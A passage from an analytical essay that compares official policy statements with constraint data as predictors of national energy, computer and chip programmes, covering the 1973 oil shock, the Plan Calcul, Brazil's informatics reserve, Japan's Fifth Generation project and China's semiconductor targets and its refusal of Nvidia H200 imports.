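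Price controls explain part of this. Nixon had capped oil prices in 1971, and the caps held American oil below the world price after the shock. Drivers and factories felt less of the increase, so they used more oil than they would have without the caps. Producers earned less from new wells at home, so they had less reason to drill, and imports made up the difference. Duffield adds that the government kept petrol taxes much lower than in Western Europe and Japan. *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that the controls, combined with rules on who could receive imported oil, turned a price rise into a shortage.

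Divided authority made the controls hard to remove. In his speech Nixon praised Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, for working on an emergency energy bill, and said he expected to sign it before Congress went home in December. Jackson wanted to extend the price controls, but Nixon's economic advisers wanted to abolish them. As the Watergate scandal worsened, Nixon needed the support of conservative Republicans who agreed with his advisers, and he vetoed Jackson's bill. In 1975 his successor, Gerald Ford, negotiated what The Common Reader's *Fueling the American Decline* calls a "muddled compromise."

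The contrast with France is clearest in nuclear power. Nixon asked regulators to cut the time to bring a plant into service from ten years to six, about what EDF achieved. But American utilities faced rising costs, changing safety rules and public opposition, and each decided for itself whether to build. Chalmers reports that new reactor orders peaked in 1973 and fell to zero in 1979.

### Japan and West Germany

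Japan was even more exposed than France and could have committed to reactors as France did. It built some, but it also bought liquefied natural gas and concentrated on using less energy. The government raised taxes on oil products and pushed industry, which used up to two-thirds of the country's energy, to conserve. Duffield reports that the energy Japan needed for each unit of GDP fell by a third between 1973 and 1985. Oil's share of its energy fell by 21 percentage points. Yet Japan still imported 83% of its energy in 1990, because it had partly replaced foreign oil with other foreign fuels.

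West Germany also relied on conservation. Duffield cites one estimate that puts the eventual savings at about a quarter of the country's oil consumption in the late 1980s. West Germany added nuclear power and bought gas from the Soviet Union, signing further long-term contracts in the early 1980s. According to IEA figures, Germany's dependence on imported energy hardly changed between 1973 and 1990.

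### Why the same pressure led to different policies

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry (1986), in *The irony of state strength*, compared the four countries and traced their different policies to their institutions. He assumes that officials everywhere wanted to protect the national interest. But they could use only the instruments they already had, such as state-owned energy companies or influence over bank lending. These instruments change slowly, so in a crisis a government tends to rely on the ones it has.

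France had a state electricity company, EDF, and its government could steer credit to chosen industries. Japan's government also influenced lending, but Ikenberry stresses that it had to negotiate with party politicians, interest groups and a larger private banking system, which left it less room to direct money to a single programme. West Germany left more to prices and private firms. The United States had no national energy company, and its president and Congress could not agree on what oil should cost.

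More intervention does not always make a government stronger, which is the irony in Ikenberry's title. He quotes a British civil servant as saying that a government's power can shrink as it takes on more responsibilities, because each one ties up some of its capacity. EDF may be an example, since it failed to cancel any reactors long after the demand forecasts had proved wrong.

Ikenberry used interviews and original documents only for the American case, and relied on other scholars' work in English for the rest. Four countries are also too few to separate the effect of institutions from that of coal or oil reserves. *The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation* (2021) uses the same shock to test a similar idea statistically across the rich countries of the OECD. It finds that independent bureaucracies, and systems in which the state bargains with organised business and labour, make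 it easier to impose costs on producers, while proportional elections and strong welfare states make it easier to impose costs on consumers. Meckling, Lipscy and colleagues, in *Why nations lead or lag in energy transitions*, apply the argument to the price shock that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A forecaster could have observed these institutions in 1973, although they are neither official statements nor material limits. They are closest to Papic's political constraints, and they fit the finding that coalitions keep fewer election pledges than single-party governments. The best evidence here that they matter is the comparison between France and Japan, which both depended heavily on imports but chose different policies.

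### How a policy can remove a constraint

For the first seven years after the shock, France's dependence on imported energy was the kind of constraint Papic has in mind. France imported 75% of its energy in 1973 and still imported 73% in 1980, because few of the new reactors had been finished. By 1990 the share had fallen to 50%. France had made reducing this constraint a goal of policy, and the new reactors removed much of it. These figures make France look more independent than it was, because the IEA counts nuclear power as domestic energy even when the uranium is imported.

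A forecaster can therefore treat a constraint as fixed when relieving it would take longer than the period the forecast covers. For longer forecasts, the forecaster needs to know whether the government is trying to remove the constraint, and statements, budgets and orders are the natural evidence. The same reasoning applies to a shortage of grid capacity for data centres, as in Ireland and New York today, which lasts only until someone builds the lines and power stations.

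Constraints can also ease without action by the government concerned. Hervey (1992), in *An Examination of Change in Energy Dependence and Efficiency*, notes that oil fell from around $30 a barrel to $10 in the 1980s, which weakened the case for the most expensive alternatives. Removing one constraint can also create another. Duffield argues that the choices of the 1970s help explain later worries about foreign gas in Germany and ageing reactors in France. In 2022, when EDF had to shut reactors to check for corrosion, French nuclear output fell to 282 terawatt-hours, compared with a ten-year average of 395, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in France*.

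### The four questions for France and the United States

Messmer's statement implied that France would build reactors quickly. The constraint data of early 1974 implied that France would move away from oil, but not that it would choose reactors over gas or conservation. The data also gave reasons to doubt that France could deliver the reactors, since its earlier home-grown ones had performed badly and EDF had started its first two pressurised water reactors only in 1970. The orders and the reactors followed, so the statement better predicted France's direction and commitment, and delivery up to about 1990. Data on electricity demand better predicted delivery by 2000, because they showed by the end of the 1970s that France would not need 120 reactors.

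Waiting a few months would have helped. The 16 orders of 1974 were a costly signal, and much stronger evidence than a broadcast.

The official US target was energy self-sufficiency by 1980. Whether that looked achievable depended on which constraints a forecaster counted. It could have seemed so from coal reserves alone, since Nixon pointed out that the country had half the world's known coal. But domestic oil output had been falling since 1970 while demand rose. By Nixon's own figure, a nuclear plant took ten years to bring into service, so one begun in November 1973 would not have run until 1983. These constraints implied that the country would miss the target, and it did.

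The constraint data were clearly better than official statements at predicting delivery. The two did about equally well on direction, because Washington pursued independence through research, Alaskan oil and fuel-economy standards for cars, but its price controls also encouraged imports. Neither predicted commitment well, since no count of barrels would have predicted the fight over prices. The best warning was in Nixon's speech, where he complained that Congress had not passed one of the major energy bills he had asked for. The United States eventually produced more energy than it used, and the EIA reports that it was a net exporter in 2024, 44 years after the target date.

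## National computer programmes in France, Brazil and Japan

Between the 1960s and the early 1990s, several governments tried to build their own computer industries while IBM and other American firms dominated the world market. These programmes are the closest precedents for national AI plans, because those governments also worried about depending on machines that another country controlled. France acted after the US government refused to license powerful computers for its nuclear programme. Brazil was short of dollars to pay for imports. Japan had neither problem, but its programme still missed its goals.

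### France: a refused licence and the Plan Calcul

In the early 1960s France was building nuclear weapons that it would not commit to NATO, and the United States did not want to help. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, put that policy in writing in *National Security Action Memorandum, NSAM 294* (1964). The same year the American firms Control Data and IBM announced very fast scientific computers, and the French atomic energy commission (CEA) wanted them. Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

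Late in 1964, Secretary of State Rusk was considering two French computer orders and a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, he recommended sending the uranium, because the United States had promised it in 1959 and refusing would barely slow the French. He put off a decision on the computers, which he thought depended largely on whether blocking them would hamper the French weapons programme enough to justify interfering with trade.

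France was also worried because General Electric had bought a majority of Machines Bull, the largest French computer maker, in 1964, and Bull had then dropped two of its own models. In July 1966 President Charles de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry that could compete with IBM. That December the government set up the programme's main company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), with private shareholders and state subsidies.

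Someone who knew only about the refused licence could have predicted that France would start a programme, but would probably have been wrong about what it would make. The refused machines were among the fastest in the world and did scientific calculations, whereas Mounier-Kuhn describes the plan's aim as a mid-range line of business computers, with only vague ideas for a large one. The Plan Calcul also went on for nearly nine years, although the licence problem eased almost at once. In October 1966, before CII existed, the two governments agreed that the civilian side of the CEA could buy American computers, and it had a Control Data 6600 a year later.

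The embargo on the weapons division lasted much longer. In 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told the French that he would look favourably on a request for a newer Control Data machine, the 7600, and they ordered one. The following year Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told him, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, that officials were resisting the licence because guidance from 1964 and 1966 still forbade it. He turned down their proposal to approve a single computer. In the spring of 1976 he recommended an exception in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, arguing that French weapons were now so advanced that a refusal would slow the work but not stop it. France had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. For more than a year, the written guidance from the 1960s had predicted American licensing better than Kissinger's assurance to the French.

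### Did cost end the Plan Calcul?

Michel Chauty, a senator who reviewed the 1976 budget for the Senate's economic committee, published yearly figures for the plan in *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique* (Chauty, 1975). The table uses these figures and adds his three kinds of aid together.

| | 1967 | 1970 | 1972 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public aid to computing (million francs) | 100 | 179 | 193 | 310 |
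| CII's turnover (million francs) | 234 | 358 | 650 | 1,450 |
| CII's share of the French market | 3% | 4% | 7.1% | 12% |

The plan's cost was rising, but aid fell from 43% to 21% of CII's turnover. A forecaster watching this ratio would have expected the government to continue the plan.

Instead, in May 1975, the industry minister, Michel d'Ornano, announced that CII would merge with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to Machines Bull. Chauty lists planned state payments totalling 2,340 million francs: 1,200 million in operating subsidies, 765 million to cover CII's accounts until the merger took effect in March 1976, 250 million to finish its large computers and 125 million for Honeywell-Bull shares. The aid he records from 1967 to 1974, with no figure for 1969, totals about 1,370 million. Ending the plan therefore cost more than running it had, although inflation accounts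 for some of the difference. The state also promised 4,000 million francs of public orders and agreed to compensate the new company if the orders fell short.

Politics explains the timing better than cost does, although cost mattered. The 765 million covered less than fifteen months, at about twice the 1974 rate of aid, so continuing would also have been expensive. In 1973 CII had joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in a European venture called Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. That year France elected Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a long-standing opponent of the Plan Calcul. One of CII's French shareholders, the Compagnie générale d'électricité, objected to Siemens leading the European industry, and Unidata collapsed.

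D'Ornano told the National Assembly that the merger would safeguard national independence and create a competitive group. De Gaulle's government had given much the same reasons for setting up CII, so nobody could have told from the stated goal whether France was starting its national champion or selling half of it to an American firm.

D'Ornano also argued that a computer maker needed about 10% of the world market to pay for its investments, partly because customers usually rented their machines. The merged company would have 11%. CII's lack of scale was visible from the start, since it had 3% of the French market in 1967 and IBM had over half of almost every European market in 1971. An observer could have predicted trouble for CII from these shares, but not when it would come. Chauty did not accept that size was the main problem and blamed officials for neglecting sales.

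The state could create demand only where it was the buyer. Between January 1971 and January 1975, CII's share of the computers in French government offices rose from 16.5% to 34%, nearly three times its share of the whole market. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, concludes that the government ended up with the arsenal system it had wanted to avoid, in which the state funds a product, directs its development and then buys it.

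The merger did not end the state's spending, either. France nationalised Bull in 1982, and by the end of 1992 the company had received 13.5 billion francs in capital from the state and France Telecom, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. The government was ready to add another 7 billion.

### Brazil: a market reserved for local makers

The higher oil prices of the 1970s left Brazil short of foreign currency while its computer imports were growing. In 1977 the military government reserved the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but foreign companies could not sell microcomputers there. The informatics law of October 1984 gave the reserve a legal basis and limited it to eight years. Other countries also protected their computer makers, but Luzio's dissertation, *The Brazilian Microcomputer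 Industry*, singles out Brazil for how much protection it gave and how firmly it excluded foreign companies.

Brazil developed a domestic computer industry. Local firms made 614 microcomputers in 1980 and over 157,000 in 1985. Most were copies of American designs, first Apple and other 8-bit machines and later the IBM PC.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated how much protection cost Brazilian computer buyers. They collected prices for 513 Brazilian models from newspaper price lists published between 1984 and 1992. To compare machines with different features, they estimated how much each feature (memory, hard disk, type of processor and so on) added to the price. They then estimated what the average Brazilian computer of 1984 would have cost in the United States and followed both prices over time.

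The paper concludes that a similar machine cost 70% to 100% more in Brazil, and that Brazilian makers were three to five years behind. Its yearly ratios imply a smaller premium, 87% in 1984 but only 27% in 1988. The comparison uses the official exchange rate, which the government froze more than once, so no single year's figure is reliable. The direction of the difference is clear enough, since Brazilian computers cost more in every year compared.

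Their estimate of buyers' losses uses a simple formula:

loss = k × sales × (1 + k × e ÷ 2)

The share of the price that buyers would have saved by importing is k, and e measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Luzio and Greenstein set e at 1.5 from American data. In 1984 the American price was 53.4% of the Brazilian one, so k was 0.466. Legal sales were $126.5 million, which gives a loss of about $80 million. The total for 1984 to 1988 is $716 million, a third of what buyers spent on legal machines. Luzio and Greenstein call this a lower bound because it leaves out the harm to businesses that did without better computers. The total counts buyers' losses and doesn't subtract the part that went to Brazilian firms as profit.

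Government policy caused part of the gap. Computer makers had to buy Brazilian components, which cost two to five times the world price. Many individuals bought smuggled machines, which by one estimate made up 65% of the PC market in 1991. Large companies and public bodies could not, because inspectors would have caught them. Seward, in a study of the reserve's decline, adds that firms doing serious research were often at a disadvantage against rivals that smuggled parts or copied foreign technology. Critics also complained that the government was slow to keep its promise to spend 2% of national output on research. By early 1987 even Colonel Edison Dytz, who helped design the 1984 law, was attacking the policy.

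Beck takes a more favourable view in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, arguing that Brazil persuaded its own banks and industrial groups to invest in computers, developed local technical skills and limited the power of foreign firms for more than a decade. This is compatible with Luzio and Greenstein's results, because a government can bargain successfully with IBM and still leave its citizens with expensive computers.

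The United States put pressure on Brazil throughout. Ronald Reagan ordered a trade investigation in 1985, and in 1987 he threatened tariffs on $105 million of Brazilian exports after Brazil refused to let local firms license Microsoft's operating system. Brazil gave way on software and the United States never imposed the tariffs, but the reserve survived. Brazilian politics ended it when Fernando Collor, who took office in March 1990, kept a campaign promise to phase out protection by the end of 1992.

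Collor's promise had effects before the law changed, as buyers postponed purchases, firms slashed prices and many engineers lost their jobs. In Luzio and Greenstein's data, prices adjusted for features fell by 4.6% a quarter before 1990 and by 15% a quarter afterwards. The 1984 law had set the date when the reserve was due to end. Governments often extend such deadlines, so the law alone was not conclusive, but together with Collor's pledge it was a very good guide.

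### Japan: the Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Engineers grouped existing computers into four generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth generation would differ in how it worked, and MITI's planners described machines that could reason, hold a conversation, translate and understand pictures.

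The project's planners bet on logic programming and parallel computing. Instead of listing the steps the computer has to take, as in an ordinary program, a logic programmer writes facts and rules, such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z", and the computer works out the answers. In parallel computing, many processors share the work. The planners aimed for 100 million to one billion logical steps a second, at a time when an ordinary workstation managed about 100,000.

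Logic programming and parallel hardware were hard to combine. A language like Prolog tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back and tries the next. This automatic search was much of its attraction for AI, but it is hard to spread across hundreds of processors because each may be following a path that another has to undo. The project's researchers therefore used a language in which every rule begins with a test, called a guard. If several rules pass their tests, the computer picks one and permanently drops the others. Parallel machines could run this language efficiently, but programmers had to write the search themselves.

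Japan appeared to have everything it needed, since it led the world in memory chips, its electronics firms were among the strongest, and MITI had already run successful joint research. Early accounts put the government's planned share of the programme at about 100 billion yen over ten years, some $450 million at the time, and MITI hoped companies would match it. Companies lent researchers but did not match the money, and the government spent a little over 50 billion yen. Because the yen had risen, that was still worth about $400 million in 1992, so comparing the dollar figures hides most of the shortfall.

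The project's institute, ICOT, used the money to build several working parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, along with a programming language and an operating system. Almost nobody bought the computers, because ordinary microprocessors ran the software people already had and improved so quickly that specialised hardware lost its advantage within a few years. In 1992 MITI offered the project's software free to anyone. Computers did eventually translate and converse, but they learned to do so from huge amounts of text, mostly on chips first designed for graphics.

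More money would probably not have changed this. The companies' reluctance to pay was the only warning an outsider could have seen, and it was ambiguous, because companies often let a government pay for long-term research they think is worthwhile.

Japan's announcement did predict what other governments would do. In response, the United States began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, spending $1 billion over ten years, and Britain began its Alvey Programme in 1984. Both programmes were under way long before anyone knew whether the Japanese machines would work.

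### The three countries compared

| | France | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What statements implied | A French industry able to rival IBM | Technological autonomy behind a market closed until 1992 | Machines that reason, converse and translate within ten years |
| What constraint data implied | Build the refused computers at home; CII too small to last alone | Fewer imports; dear and dated local machines | Success |
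| What happened | Business computers, 12% of the home market, then a merger | A protected industry that lagged, opened on schedule | Working prototypes with hardly any users |
| Better on direction | Statements | Both right | Both right |
| Better on commitment | Statements on the start, neither on the end | Statements | Statements, though spending was about half the plan |
| Better on delivery | Constraints | Constraints | Neither |

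### What carries over to AI

France's experience suggests that refusing a licence can lead a country to start a national programme, and that relaxing the refusal will not necessarily stop it. By October 1966, CII had backers and officials with a stake in it, regardless of what the CEA could buy from America. The same may apply to China, where the government has kept Nvidia's H200 out even though Washington had licensed it.

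A forecaster can also look at what buyers do when they have a choice. France's CII sold far better to government offices than to other customers, and Brazilians bought smuggled PCs when they could. If only public bodies buy a national AI chip or model, its sales are weak evidence of its quality.

Japan's case also raises the question of how much a programme depends on one technical idea, which neither official strategies nor resource data show. A government that buys general-purpose AI chips for its universities leaves researchers free to change methods, while one that pays for a chip designed around today's AI models takes a risk closer to MITI's.

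Brazil's method of catching up is mostly unavailable now. Its firms could copy a PC using parts bought on the open market, but making advanced AI chips requires manufacturing equipment that is itself under export control. A company that cannot buy the chips can still sometimes rent them in a data centre abroad.

The largest difference today is private money. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, American private AI investment in 2024 was more than a hundred times the Fifth Generation's entire ten-year budget, even after adjusting for inflation. In the 1980s a ministry could choose the technology for a whole national effort. Today companies in the United States make most of those choices, and the government influences them mainly through licences, permits and access to power. The government's AI budget is therefore a poor measure of how much gets built there.

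## China: chip targets and the refusal of Nvidia imports

For years, newspapers and analysts reported that Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, committed China to making 70% of its own chips by 2025. Local suppliers met about a third of demand that year. The target was a bad forecast of output, but the ambition behind it was a much better guide to Beijing's import policy in 2026, when it kept out American chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy.

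### Where the 70% came from

The State Council (2015), China's cabinet, published the plan that May. The plan described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong" and admitted that the country relied heavily on foreign suppliers for key technology. It called for 70% self-sufficiency in "core basic components and key basic materials" across the whole economy, according to *Made in China 2025* (2025), a study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress. *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, a summary by USITO, a trade group for American technology firms, gives aerospace, communications, railways and domestic appliances as examples. Chips may have counted as components, but the 70% target covered far more than chips.

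*Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), a separate document from the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, set targets for chips. A vice-premier led the committee, but its targets were not binding. Chinese output was to meet 49% of the country's chip demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030, with no overall figure for 2025. The narrower chip targets for 2025 were well below 70%. Chinese-made mobile phone chips were to take 40% of the home market, and servers with Chinese-made processors more than 30%.

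*The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (Kim and VerWey, 2019) reports that planners raised the overall targets in 2017 to 58% for 2020 and 80% for 2030. The midpoint between the 2020 and 2030 targets is 62% in the first version of the roadmap and 69% in the revised one. A 70% target for 2025 is therefore close to what the revised roadmap implied and is a fair test, even though the people who quoted it probably took it from the target for components.

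### What share of its chips China makes

The self-sufficiency rate is the value of the chips a country produces divided by the value of the chips it buys. Analysts disagree about both numbers.

Analysts disagree about whether China's chip production should include the output of foreign-owned factories. The roadmap's planners counted every factory in China, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and TSMC. Kim and VerWey, who worked for the US International Trade Commission, estimate that foreign companies produced most of the chips made in China in 2018.

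China's share of world chip demand depends on whether the count includes chips that leave the country again inside exported phones and computers. In 2016 its share was about 54% with those chips included and, by Kim and VerWey's estimate, about 20% without them. A self-sufficiency rate based on the smaller share would be more than two and a half times as high.

These choices affected the target from the start. The planners thought China already met 41% of its own chip demand in 2015. IC Insights, an American market research firm, put the figure for 2014 at 15.1%.

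The table gives the main estimates. The 2014 and 2019 figures are IC Insights data from Ding (2020), *China ‘Unlikely’ to Reach Goal of 70% Self-Sufficiency in Chip Production*, and the 2020 figure is from IC Insights' *China Forecast to Fall Far Short of its "Made in China 2025" Goals for ICs* (2021). The 2024 figure for chips is from the newspaper Nikkei, as reported in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026). The figures for equipment and for all chips in 2025 are the Review Commission's. The AI chip figure is 100% minus Nvidia's share, which the consultancy Hutong Research estimates at 55%, as quoted by Kok and colleagues.

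| What the figure counts | Year | Share of Chinese demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from all factories in China, foreign-owned ones included | 2014 | 15.1% |
| The same | 2020 | 15.9% |
| Chips from companies based on the mainland | 2019 | 6.1% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 2024 | 33% |
| Chips from local manufacturers | End of 2025 | About 30% |
| AI chips from anyone but Nvidia | 2025 | 45% |
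| Chinese-made chipmaking equipment | Late 2024 | 16% |

Chinese output grew quickly, but a jump from 6.1% to 33% in five years is too steep to reflect growth alone. The two sources probably count different things. All of the estimates are far below 70%.

China did best in mature chips, which are made with older processes of 28 nanometres or more and used in cars, appliances and power grids. (Smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips.) The Review Commission reports that Chinese firms' share of world capacity for mature logic chips rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023. Many analysts place China at least two years behind the leaders in advanced chips. In 2023 its equipment makers could meet only 9.6% of domestic demand for the machines that make 20- to 14-nanometre chips.

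### What forecasters said at the time

In May 2020, five years before the deadline, IC Insights predicted that factories in China would meet 20.7% of the country's chip demand in 2024. It based this forecast on China's small production base and on American restrictions that were making advanced equipment harder to buy.

IC Insights' forecast was about 12 percentage points too low if Nikkei's 33% is comparable, and lower still if foreign-owned factories are added. The 70% target was about 40 points too high. American restrictions may help explain why the forecast was too low, because the rules that limited what Chinese factories could make also gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from them.

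Kim and VerWey wrote in 2019 that they were "highly skeptical" of the roadmap's growth figures. They singled out graphics processors, the type of chip now used for AI, in which they thought Chinese firms were five to ten years behind. They said fully Chinese versions "almost certainly would not come to be" on the planners' schedule, because it takes too long to accumulate engineers and patents. Chinese firms now sell AI chips in quantity, including Huawei's Ascend, but Nvidia still had more than half of the market in 2025.

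### Rhodium's verdict, sector by sector

Made in China 2025 covered ten sectors, including chips. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) assesses the whole plan. The consultancy Rhodium Group prepared the study for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, and drew partly on interviews and surveys of the Chamber's members in China. The Chamber describes the study as independent, but its members compete with the companies being assessed. The Review Commission, which published its own scorecard six months later, isn't neutral either, because its remit is the effect of trade with China on American security.

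| Sector | Boullenois and colleagues | Review Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Globally competitive | Met most targets |
| Ships | Globally competitive | Met most targets |
| Clean energy and electrical equipment | Globally competitive | Met most targets |
| High-speed rail | Globally competitive | Missed export goals but a world leader |
| Farm machinery | Globally competitive | Fell short |
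| Medicines and medical devices | Fewer device imports, but dependent on foreign firms for biomedicines | Met most targets |
| Robots | Well placed to advance | 52% of the home market, against a target of 70% |
| High-end machine tools | Highly dependent on foreign firms | About 33% of the home market, against a target of 80% |
| Airliners | Highly dependent on foreign firms | Mixed |
| Chips | Fewer memory imports, but dependent on foreign firms for the most advanced chips | Missed |

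The Review Commission and Rhodium disagree about medicines and farm machinery, mostly because the Commission compared results with the planners' targets while Rhodium compared Chinese firms with foreign ones.

Rhodium found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support) or were too new to have an established leader. The Review Commission adds that China missed its goals where a few strong foreign companies already dominated and guarded their intellectual property. A forecaster could have seen in 2015 that chipmaking needs capital and has a huge home market, but also has some of the strongest incumbents in the world.

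The Review Commission judges that China broadly met its targets in half of the sectors. Forecasters can use this as a rough base rate for Chinese industrial targets. It is somewhat lower than the 61% of election pledges that governing parties at least partly fulfil. Some of the targets China met were easy, since it was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015.

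The plan did better at predicting where money would go. By 2024, state-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion, about three times what the American CHIPS Act set aside for chip production. Officials stopped using the plan's name in 2018, after foreign governments had begun to complain about it, but the policy and the investment continued. According to Rhodium, tax breaks for innovation grew by an average of 28.8% a year between 2018 and 2022.

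### The new goal of 80% by 2030

In 2026 thirteen senior executives from companies such as the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura proposed that China reach 80% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2030, according to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*. Their proposal follows the government's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which makes chips a priority, but it is an industry goal, not a state target. Planners adopted the same 80% figure for 2030 in 2017.

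TrendForce reports that the executives also want a test production line for 7-nanometre chips that uses only Chinese equipment, and stable production at 14 nanometres. The 2015 roadmap had already set a target of mass production at 16 and 14 nanometres by 2020. The new 14-nanometre goal may be more demanding if the executives mean production on Chinese machines.

Chinese suppliers would have to gain almost eight percentage points a year to go from 33% in 2024 to 80% in 2030. The rise from 6.1% to 33%, which probably exaggerates their progress, averaged a little over five points a year. Even at that pace, they would reach only about 65% in 2030.

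### How the 2025 target scores

In 2015, official statements implied that China would make 60% to 70% of its chips by 2025. The constraint data (IC Insights' count, the lack of Chinese equipment and the strength of foreign incumbents) implied a much smaller share. The actual share was about 30%.

Official statements predicted the direction of China's policy better than constraints did, although the direction was easy to predict because Beijing had been promoting home-grown technology since at least 2006. Statements also better predicted China's commitment, since funding followed and continued. Constraints were clearly better at predicting what China would deliver, even though forecasters who relied on them underestimated how much it would build.

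### Chips, factories, memory and power in 2026

China missed this target and now needs far more computing capacity than its factories can supply. SMIC has almost no spare capacity, and the price of a server with eight H200 chips had passed 6 million yuan (about $890,000) by the end of October, according to AsiaOne. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US bans from sale to China, cost more than 20 million yuan on the unofficial market.

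Memory is a second weak point. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Rhodium counts memory among China's successes in reducing imports, but China did this largely by pressing foreign firms to build factories there, and those firms can still keep their best technology at home. Tom's Hardware reports that China's CXMT aims to have 30% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, by 2030. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), Washington is reportedly considering further curbs on sales of AI memory to China.

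China generates enough electricity to run inefficient AI chips, though individual regions can run short, as Hong Kong has. Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress projects a million H100s in such centres, which suggests a total of about 3.3 million. If all of them ran in China day and night at 700 watts each, they would use about 20 terawatt-hours a year before cooling, or 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 that the country generates. Chinese chips that needed four times as much power for the same work would still use less than 1%.

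### The import block

President Trump cleared Nvidia's H200 chip for sale to China in December 2025. Beijing then required its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, to approve every purchase, and for months the agency approved almost nothing. In May Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the chip had not yet brought in any revenue from China, and the company left the country out of its sales outlook.

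In July Beijing relented a little, telling Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total was likely to be under 200,000, less than a fifth of the roughly one million that American licences allowed. For comparison, a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 Blackwell chips.

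A week later Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the number of H200 chips shipped to China was still "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Regulators told companies that they could use the rest in Hong Kong, but the city was short of data centres and power (now Finance, *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*).

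By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October but had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason for stopping, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100, with more memory. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore have added nearly a fifth to the 3.3 million that Chinese firms had at home and abroad, which is a rough measure of the computing power China gave up by refusing them.

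### Why Beijing refused the chips

Beijing may have refused Nvidia imports because it was following its long-stated policy of self-reliance, bargaining with Washington, or afraid of depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

Beijing blocked the H200 roughly as one would expect if its reason was self-reliance, mainly where Chinese chips could do the job. According to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026), buyers had to explain why a Chinese chip would not work. Officials were more willing to allow H200s for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted firms to favour Chinese chips for inference, the everyday running of finished models. Keeping the remaining chips in Hong Kong also protected mainland chipmakers from competition. Analysts Feng interviewed saw the July approvals as temporary relief while those chipmakers caught up.

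The bargaining explanation is harder to test, because negotiators keep their demands private. The H200 became available through trade talks, so Beijing may have hoped that turning down an older chip would get it a newer one. But if Beijing was using the block as leverage, it should have eased it in return for a concession. The one clear easing, in July, had a domestic cause. Two people familiar with the decision told The Information, a technology news site, that soaring demand for AI processors had helped persuade the authorities. Nobody has reported that Beijing asked for anything in exchange.

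Fear of dependence is the most relevant explanation for this comparison because it would make the refusal a response to a constraint. On this view, the shortage of chips in 2026 mattered less than the risk that the supply would stop. That risk was real, since Washington restricted advanced chips in 2022, allowed the H200 in 2025 and tightened other rules in November 2026. A company that had built its data centres around the H200 in spring 2026 would have lost its supplier by the autumn. Papic would probably call this a geopolitical constraint.

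However, fear of being cut off cannot fully explain the refusal. A buyer who expects to lose a supplier normally stocks up, and there were 600,000 chips just across the border. China has stocked up on the machines that make chips. American exports of such equipment to China have grown nearly fourfold since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies* (2026). Washington can cut off machines as easily as chips, but imported machines help Chinese chipmakers, while imported chips take their customers. Beijing also let its companies rent American chips abroad, which left them just as exposed to a change in American rules. It has cited cybersecurity as a reason to keep the H200 out, but this is unlikely to have been the deciding reason, since it allowed ByteDance and Tencent to install 10,000 each.

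Self-reliance is therefore the best of the three explanations, although fear is also a motive. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, argues that Made in China 2025 began mainly as a way to avoid the middle-income trap, the aim Papic attributed to China's leaders. Security and control over supply chains became full priorities only later. The motive matters for forecasting because a government that only feared dependence would limit every American technology, while one that is building an industry will import tools and keep out finished chips that compete with its own.

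### How Chinese companies adapted

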